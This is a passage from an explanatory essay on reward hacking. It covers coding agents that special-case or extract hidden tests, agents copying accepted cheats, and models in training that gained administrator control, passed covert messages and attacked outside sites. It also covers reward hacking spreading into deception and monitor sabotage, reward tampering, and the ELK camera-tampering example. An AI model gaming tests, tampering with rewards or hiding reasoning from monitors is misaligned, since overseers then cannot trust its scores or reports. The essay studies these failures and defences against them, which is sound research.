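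The lookup table is plainly a cheat, but not all of the gap should be called reward hacking. A programmer who builds each feature honestly but fails to make them work together would produce the same gap. This may explain why evidence on more capable models is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, which are presumably better at combining features. Zhong and colleagues, who counted only outright cheats, generally found more cheating in more capable models, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

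Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR trusted neither figure. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same software, and it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software repairs in June 2026, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution.

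### When cheating changes other behaviour

Cheating on a coding exercise does little harm by itself. METR called the behaviour it saw in 2025 relatively benign, because the cheats were obvious and the model described them openly. The greater concern is what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites several studies that found reward hacking spreading from the tasks that first produced it to unrelated ones. An early example is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), which studied reward tampering in language models. If this holds generally, a developer can't treat each exploit as a separate fault in a separate test.

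The following year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question in coding environments like those the company uses to train its released models. According to Rogero, they found that learning to reward hack sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. None of these would have helped the model pass a coding test. Anthropic then trained the model with human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

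A developer who tested that model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the problem was gone. Raters can penalise bad behaviour only where they see it, so training on ratings may have taught the model to behave well in conversation without changing its behaviour in long tasks. Similarly, the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of its users had scores that looked normal on standard tests.

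One explanation for the spread is that the model learns about itself from cheating. If training repeatedly rewards it for breaking rules it can recognise, it may come to act like a rule-breaker in general. Inoculation prompting, the most successful remedy in Anthropic's study, fits this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still cheat, but it is then following its instructions, and developers can still see which tests it exploits. Rogero reports that inoculation prompting worked better than human feedback, but that its mechanism is poorly understood and later research has found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends combining the method with other defences.

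### When one agent copies another

Companies increasingly use teams of agents that can read one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour came from what they read. Most were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. They worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expected the wrong answer. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified.

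When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, stating that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a further experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they had read this sentence, and 4 of 68 when they had not. Like the late copies of o3, these agents behaved differently when they had information about what the grader rewarded.

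When agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the label while keeping the cheat the same. 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and 68% did when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

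The label seems to act as permission, because changing it changed how many agents copied the cheat. But permission can't explain why so many copied a rejected one. The shared record also showed them how to pass the faulty test. Every correct solution failed that test, so a teammate's cheat might be the only passing code an agent had seen. If this explanation is right, rejecting a cheat but leaving it in the record removes the permission while still showing other agents the method. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting the cheat would stop the spread.

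Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, at a rate of 70% compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect came from the conversation itself.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and agents could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. An honest agent's warning about the faulty test helped if it came early enough. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did when the record already listed it as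 accepted.

Training on tests does not inevitably produce these habits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### How far the defences work

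Zhong and colleagues tried several defences on their impossible tasks:

| Defence | Model and tasks | Cheating rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, short problems | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, repository tasks | 66% → 54% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, repository tasks | 54% → 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | o3, repository tasks | 49% → 12% |

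Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks, because honest programmers use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of the honest performance. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from special-casing the tests. Hiding tests works only if models can't get hold of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show that a model may try to extract them.

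Instructions had much less effect on o3 in METR's experiment. On one research task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt told it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the differences may be chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. The strict instructions from Zhong and colleagues may have worked better because they gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems under those instructions, and Vaid's agents mostly copied accepted cheats even though they had the same kind of alternative.

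Developers can also use another model to look for cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. Using such a monitor to penalise the model during training is risky, because training then rewards cheats that the monitor misses. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models trained this way kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning. METR therefore recommends using the monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function, without penalising the model.

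Fixing exploits one at a time also has limits. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. The company discovered this when the system crashed in July 2026. It patched the holes and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other targets over the internet, apparently to cheat on tests.

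OpenAI kept training the models while the exploits were working, so it probably reinforced searching for exploits as well as the specific exploits it later patched. Patching an exploit before training begins avoids this. Once a model has learned to look for exploits, each patch removes only one of those it might find.

### Tampering with approval

An agent can tamper with a person's approval as easily as with a test score if it can change the number before it reaches the training program. The agent can't edit the person's judgement as it edits a test file, but the judgement has to be recorded and sent to the program, perhaps through a keyboard, a network and a database.

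One solution is for the overseer to score each proposed action before the agent carries it out, because an action can't corrupt a score that has already arrived. But then the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a way to get much the same protection without the wait:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
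2. It carries out one of them and asks the overseer about the other.
3. Training uses the overseer's score to make the action in the question more or less likely.

Suppose the agent can work, which the overseer scores at 1, or tamper, which the overseer scores at 0. Tampering also adds 10 to the score sent through the channel. These numbers are invented. If training uses the score that arrives after the agent acts, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper.

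Now suppose the agent asks about a separately drawn action, and its policy is still half work and half tampering. Whichever action it asks about, the agent has a 50% chance of tampering at the time, which adds 5 points on average. Questions about working therefore score an average of 1 + 5 = 6, and questions about tampering score 0 + 5 = 5. Working still leads by 1 point, the same as through a clean channel.

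In general, if *k* is the action in the question and δ(*s*, *k*) is the overseer's true score, the agent receives

δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*

where *c* is the corruption caused by the action it carried out. Because the agent drew that action independently of *k*, the expected value of *c* is the same for every question and cancels out when training compares actions. Uesato and colleagues prove that for a standard training method called policy gradients, the expected update is the same as it would be without corruption.

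They tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. A program trained on uncorrupted rewards supplied the approval, and it never penalised tampering. These are the main results:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
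| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards through a channel the agent can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results are for policy gradients, where decoupling reduced tampering to 6%, the same rate as for the agent with the protected channel. That agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% probably reflects blocks moved by accident. With another method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

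However, most of the improvement came before decoupling was added. Both kinds of approval agent used myopic optimisation, which removes the incentive to look for chances to tamper. The agents without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks while collecting apples. Decoupling would matter more if a single action could start a long series of smaller steps, as when an agent decides to "fix the module", because even a myopic agent could then tamper within one action.

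The detector failed in the way that METR warns about. It caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent that had learned to tamper. But when the researchers added the detector's penalty to training, the agent being trained learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval depends on two strong assumptions. One is that tampering changes the score by the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real situations, because an action might raise the score only for questions about that action. In the invented example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering. The agent would then get 10 for half of those questions, an average of 5, but only 1 for questions about working, so it would learn to tamper. If it started out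 tampering less than a tenth of the time, though, the average for tampering would be below 1 and training would still favour work. The researchers suggest, but have not proved, that the method may hold up more generally as long as such actions are rare enough.

The other assumption is that the overseer's approval is accurate and accounts for long-term consequences. A simulated approver met that condition in the apple experiment, but a person would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees, because the agent usually takes a different action. Decoupling also doesn't stop proposals from misleading the person judging them, as with the partial fix and its persuasive report.

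## Scoring the steps or the answer in mathematics

Decoupled approval works only if the overseer can judge an action without seeing what it leads to. Mathematics is convenient for testing this ability because researchers can score the same solution by asking people whether each step is sound or by checking whether the final answer is right. Judging a step is close to approving an action in advance, while checking the answer measures the outcome.

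### Outcome and process reward models

Developers train both kinds of reward model on solutions that a language model has written line by line. For an outcome reward model, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the model learns to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. For a process reward model, people mark the first mistake in each solution, and the model learns to predict after every line whether the work so far is correct. Developers can use either one to pick the best of many solutions or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning.

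*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where scoring the steps and scoring the answer would disagree. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. Under an outcome label, every line counts as correct, but a person checking the steps would mark the second line as a mistake.

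### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared the two schemes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people, which they counted as process-based because people had supplied every step. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions. The researchers then selected one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. These are some of the results:

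| Training | How they selected the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checks | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer checks | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same share of wrong answers, but training on answer checks led to many more flawed steps in solutions with correct answers. The figures for flawed steps are rough because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater's objection is enough to count as a flaw. Answer checks also needed far less human work, at most four tokens (short pieces of text) per problem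 instead of hundreds.

Training a model on the outcome reward model's scores, instead of directly on answer checks, cut flawed steps from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the reward model had learned only from final answers. The reward model's predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found the same pattern of agreement on harder problems.

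### Harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. A ten-step solution scores 0.90 if the model gives every step a 99% chance of being correct, but 0.18 if it gives one of those steps only a 20% chance.

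The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

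These two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and varied only the kind of label. Reward models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data, even when the large model supplied the outcome labels and could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Step labels probably helped because they show where a solution went wrong, which the reward model must infer when it has only outcome labels. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers because they had too few step labels.

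Lightman and colleagues argued that step scoring was both safer and more effective, so developers would have no reason to avoid it. But they tested only how well a reward model selects from existing solutions. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions, and a model can learn to exploit its reward during such training. Their labellers also knew the correct final answer, which an overseer often does not. The researchers had used answer checks to choose most of the solutions for labelling, looking for ones that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer.

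Having people label each step is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scored steps automatically. A model writes several continuations from each step, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations do, the step scores 0.75. On MATH, a reward model trained on these scores was better at choosing among solutions from open models than one trained on OpenAI's human labels, perhaps because the human labels described GPT-4's solutions and there were only a quarter as many. But these scores are still based on outcomes, so a false step can score well if the model usually corrects it later.

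### Why developers chose answer checks

Despite the case for scoring steps, developers trained the leading reasoning models of 2025 mainly on checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. For a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used no human solutions and no reward model. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded each solution for having the right answer and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Training then compared each solution with the others in its group:

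advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 solutions use the required format, so only their answers affect how they compare. Four are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training reinforces each right solution with a strength of 1.73 and discourages each wrong one with a strength of 0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

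DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics, whether they scored steps or answers, mainly because a model tends to exploit them during long training. It had seen this happen with its own reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. So when training the final R1 model, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. An answer check also needs no retraining as the model being trained changes, and it leaves that model free to find ways of reasoning that people would not have demonstrated.

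DeepSeek had tried process reward models and reported further difficulties. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and intermediate steps are hard to check. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label steps at the necessary scale. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. Its account of the failed attempts contains no figures, so it is better evidence of what one leading developer decided than of how badly step scoring performs.

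R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, since the answer check didn't require it to be readable. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. The checks are also sometimes wrong. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared several programs for checking mathematical answers and found that some often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Even the program Skywork's developers preferred could fail when a right answer was in an unusual format. These faults are smaller than the gaps that coding agents exploit in software tests, because a model that can submit only a number has few ways to get a wrong answer accepted.

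Later work has found that learned scores of both kinds can fail on unfamiliar problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that step scores tracked correctness less closely on problems unlike those used in training. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) studied a type of language model that does not write text from left to right. On MATH problems, an outcome reward model trained on MATH beat step-by-step guidance by 9.85 percentage points, but one trained on grade-school problems picked right answers only about 7% of the time, compared with 17.2% for majority voting.

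### The return of step scores and rubrics

Checking the final answer doesn't help when the task is to prove a theorem, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the reasoning is in doubt. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to judging the reasoning. Mathematicians scored proofs against written criteria, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. The researchers then trained a model, the verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score.

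At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The checking model's average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

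They then used the verifier to train a model that writes a proof and assesses it. The reward was

0.76 × (the proof's score) + 0.24 × (the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment)

If the verifier gives a proof 0, the model earns up to 0.24 for admitting the errors and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. This rewards honesty only about errors that the verifier can find. If the verifier misses one, the model earns the full reward for confidently claiming that the proof is correct. The results suggest that the verifier missed few errors. Mathematicians who examined the final model's proofs gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

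As of 2026, developers are applying similar methods well beyond mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use rubrics to score writing, medical conversations and instruction-following. In some of them, models write or revise the rubrics during training. One coding method adds a reward for good reasoning, but only if the finished program is correct.

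Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used a similar combination to train a critique model, which compares two answers, explains their faults and picks the better one. The outcome reward depends on whether the model picks the answer that people preferred, which it can do by luck because there are only two choices. Across several leading models, 20% to 30% of correct picks came with flawed critiques, a mismatch that was extremely rare in mathematics.

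A simple calculation with invented numbers explains the difference. Suppose a model reasons soundly 60% of the time and is then always right. If unsound reasoning reaches the right number in a mathematics problem 1% of the time, fewer than 1% of its right answers have unsound reasoning behind them. If unsound reasoning picks the better of two answers half the time, the figure is

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 25%

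Wang and colleagues therefore added a process reward for critiques that made the same main points as a human critic. They first measured this by recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, and the model learned to make too many criticisms. They then switched to the F1 score, which also depends on the share of the model's points that match the human's. After long training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its answers became very long and its process reward rose, while its outcome reward fell.

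The paper does not explain exactly how repetition raised the score, but the formula allows it if the program counts each repeated point separately. Suppose a human makes two points, and the model makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision, the share of its own points that match, is 1/4. The F1 score is

2 × (1/4 × 1/2) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.33

This score is below the 0.5 needed for the process reward. If the model repeats the matching point until it appears ten times, its precision rises to 10/13 and its F1 score to 0.61, so it earns the reward without adding anything new. Wang and colleagues responded by instructing the model that compares critiques to check for repetition first.

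In the paper's final method, a critique earns the process reward only if its verdict is right. This limits the damage from the exploit, but a model can still raise its average reward by getting more critiques approved, even if fewer of its verdicts are right. If a right verdict earns 1 and an approved critique adds another 1, a model that is right 80% of the time and has half of those critiques approved averages 1.2, while one that is right 70% of the time and has 90% approved averages 1.33. The process reward still improved accuracy, which averaged 64.8% across the paper's tests, compared with 61.6% without the reward and 62.8% when wrong verdicts could earn it too.

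### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker removes the problem of right answers with bad reasoning. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If one step fails, the program rejects the whole proof, however elegantly it is written. Scoring the outcome therefore also scores the steps, and nobody has to define or label them. Unlike software tests, which try only some inputs, a checked proof holds for every case the theorem covers.

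These properties make proof checking the most favourable case for outcome scoring. Yang and colleagues list acceptance by a formal checker among the outcomes that can be used as a training reward. A formal checker can provide this reward even for problems that no person has solved, whereas an ordinary answer check needs someone to know the answer.

In late 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. A committee of five experts reviewed the work. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computer settled whether the formal proof was valid. People had the harder task of deciding whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still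 comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on, which proof checkers do not test for.

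A badly written statement can make a proof worthless. Suppose someone translating a claim about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on accidentally restricts it to those below 0. There are none, so Lean will accept a proof of the claim whatever it says. A model in training would probably find such statements the easiest to prove, and a system that writes both the theorem and the proof can score higher by choosing a weak theorem. The remedy is for someone else to write or approve the statement, as the committee did. That person approves a few definitions in advance, which are usually much shorter than the proof, and everything else is scored by outcome.

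### Tasks without a checker

In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so rewarding right answers also favours good reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because a model can, for example, raise satisfaction ratings by manipulating users. Before relying on an outcome measure, a developer needs to know how often bad methods produce good scores. Wang and colleagues estimated this by comparing a sample of critiques with human ones. For other tasks, a developer could have experts examine a sample of high-scoring work.

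Scoring the steps avoids that problem only if the overseer understands them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. A program can measure a finished layout's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Step labels may also work less well on tasks with no known answer than they did in mathematics, because Lightman and colleagues' labellers could see the answer.

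Step scores are also safer for choosing among a model's finished attempts than for training it for a long time, because training makes solutions that fool the scorer more common. How training uses the scores also matters. Uesato and colleagues sometimes treated each step as a separate episode, which is a form of myopic optimisation.

People score the steps a model writes down, and Uesato and colleagues caution that these need not match the computation that produces the answer. This does not matter in a formal proof, because the written steps establish the theorem however the model found them. But an agent that recommends a medical treatment or a business plan could write reasonable steps that had little to do with its choice. An overseer who approved every step would then learn little about what the agent will do when its actual reasons and its stated reasons favor different actions.

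## When the real outcome cannot be seen

Nobody can examine every consequence of running a factory or a security system the way a proof checker examines every line of a proof. People judge such outcomes from camera footage, reports and measurements, so the score records their reaction to what they saw. A developer who tries to score these outcomes therefore collects hindsight ratings instead, and an agent can raise those ratings by controlling the evidence. Lang and colleagues' rater, for example, read only an installation log. The AI system may have information that the rater lacks, however, and developers could try to use it.

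### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the vault's many locks, sensors and machines well enough to stop a clever robber. An AI system runs them instead:

1. A predictor takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
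2. Another model, which has learned from people's judgements of footage, predicts how good the forecast footage would look to a person.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted judgement.

The owner doesn't need to understand the actions, only to recognise a good result. Suppose the search compares three plans on a night when a robber breaks in (the scores are invented):

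| Plan | Forecast footage | Predicted judgement | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A robber takes the diamond | 0.02 | Stolen |
| Trap the robber in a corridor | The lights flicker, and the diamond stays on its pedestal | 0.90 | Safe |
| Feed the camera a recording | The diamond sits undisturbed on its pedestal | 0.99 | Stolen |

The search selects the recording. Everitt and colleagues would call this input tampering, yet every part of the system has worked as designed. The forecast of what the camera will show is correct, and a person who saw that footage would be pleased.

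A second camera pointed at the first might expose the recording. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them. The search would then look for plans that fool all the sensors, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system. Developers could also refuse to build systems that choose plans people can't understand based on the plans' predicted results. But if such systems work very well, somebody will probably build one anyway.

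### Asking the predictor

The predictor has to take account of the recording to forecast footage of an undisturbed diamond. Otherwise, it would forecast footage of a theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but in a clear case like this one, the predictor gets the footage right because its calculations include the fact that the camera is no longer showing the room.

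Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows in this sense when its ordinary output doesn't reveal it. If the owner could ask whether the diamond would still be in the room and get a reliable answer, the search could reject every plan for which the answer was no, even if nobody understood how the trick worked.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can label only the cases where they can tell what happened, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

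### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it. For example, one arrow might run from "a robber is in the room" to "the diamond has moved", and another from "the diamond has moved" to "what the camera shows". Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to calculate probabilities for the rest.

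The predictor's net includes the first part of the footage, the actions, the later footage and many variables between them, some as fine-grained as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the first part of the footage and the actions, calculates probabilities for everything else, and outputs the later footage. The person's net has fewer and more familiar variables, such as the diamond's location.

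One possible reporter is the direct translator, which says what the predictor's knowledge implies:

1. It reads the predictor's conclusions about the predictor's own variables. Suppose these include one for every point in space, giving what is at that point.
2. It converts them into the person's variables. It finds the points that contain diamond, sees that they lie inside a robber's bag, and sets the person's variable for the diamond's location to "in the robber's bag".
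3. It answers from the person's variables that the diamond is gone.

Another is the human simulator, which says what a person would believe on seeing the footage:

1. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, and ignores the rest.
2. It runs the person's own reasoning on them. The diamond is visible and nothing looks wrong, so the person would conclude that it is safe.
3. It answers that the diamond is there.

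The two reporters differ only when a person would be wrong:

| Case | Truth | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, in training | There | There | There | There |
| Clumsy theft, in training | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft that fooled the labeller, in training | Gone | There | Gone | There |
| Undetectable theft, after training | Gone | No label | Gone | There |

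Suppose the training set has 10,000 questions and every label is correct. Both reporters match all 10,000 labels, so the training score doesn't favor either one. Now suppose that a single theft fooled the labeller, making one label wrong. The direct translator matches 9,999 labels, but the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake and still matches all 10,000.

A labelling mistake is harmful only if the footage would lead a person to make it. If a labeller presses the wrong key, the error is harmless because neither reporter predicts it. Checking labels twice therefore removes harmless errors more easily than harmful ones, since a second person watching the same footage would probably be fooled too.

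One mistake in 10,000 doesn't by itself determine what training produces, because training also tends to favour simple patterns. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels and corrected some of its errors. Harris and colleagues suggest this happened because the truth was simpler to fit than the truth plus the weaker model's misunderstandings. But the strong models also copied some errors, which Harris and colleagues expect most when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for many of the labels. The rule "say what a person would believe" is also simple, and it accounts for all of the labels.

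If training produces the human simulator, asking questions adds nothing, because the plan with the recording gets a reassuring answer for the same reason it got a high score.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues, who published their work through the Alignment Research Center, test each remedy with a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible predictor for which that method would produce a bad reporter.

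The builder might start with better labels. A trusted operator runs the vault, tampers with the camera in a way that would fool an observer, and labels the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The observer checks only three of them, and the operator exploits a different one. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer, so training discourages it. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100. This reporter answers every training question correctly, then fails when the AI system exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

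Perhaps training could favour the simpler reporter instead. The human simulator has to model human reasoning, while the direct translator seems to need only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to ours. The breaker replies that this dictionary grows as the two sets of variables become less alike. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, specifying which patterns of them count as a person in the room may take more work than specifying how people think. Most of the later counterexamples assume that the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator.

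In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new remedies. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Its *ELK prize results* give a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might carry out a series of thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first theft, half a second in the next, then a quarter. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record the movement. The direct translator reports a theft every time. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but then reports that the diamond is safe, although the ninth and tenth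 thefts are almost identical.

To penalise that jump, training needs a way to detect that the two thefts are almost identical, and the natural way is to compare the predictor's internal states. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to give very different answers for very similar internal states, and would be penalised for doing so.

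The most popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI model, such as one trying to guess the predictor's internal state. When two different events produce the same footage, the human simulator describes them identically, so its answers should be less useful. But the reporter can also pass on information in code, by varying the wording of the same answer or by answering arbitrarily wherever people are unsure of the truth. Developers can strip out the wording and check the answers for consistency, but the reporter will still have some freedom. Nobody watching the vault knows what is happening on the far side of the moon, so the reporter could invent events there and use them as a signal. The footage may also leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera, and then the reporter could use even that answer as part of the code. The Alignment Research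 Center calls this possibility a substantial extra assumption, and it gave full prizes to proposals that only such an assumption could defeat.

Other entrants suggested training a model on answers from a series of increasingly careful judges, noting which judge gave each answer, and then asking how a better judge than any of these would answer. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model may instead learn how the training answers were produced. It would then behave unpredictably when asked about a judge who could never have produced one.

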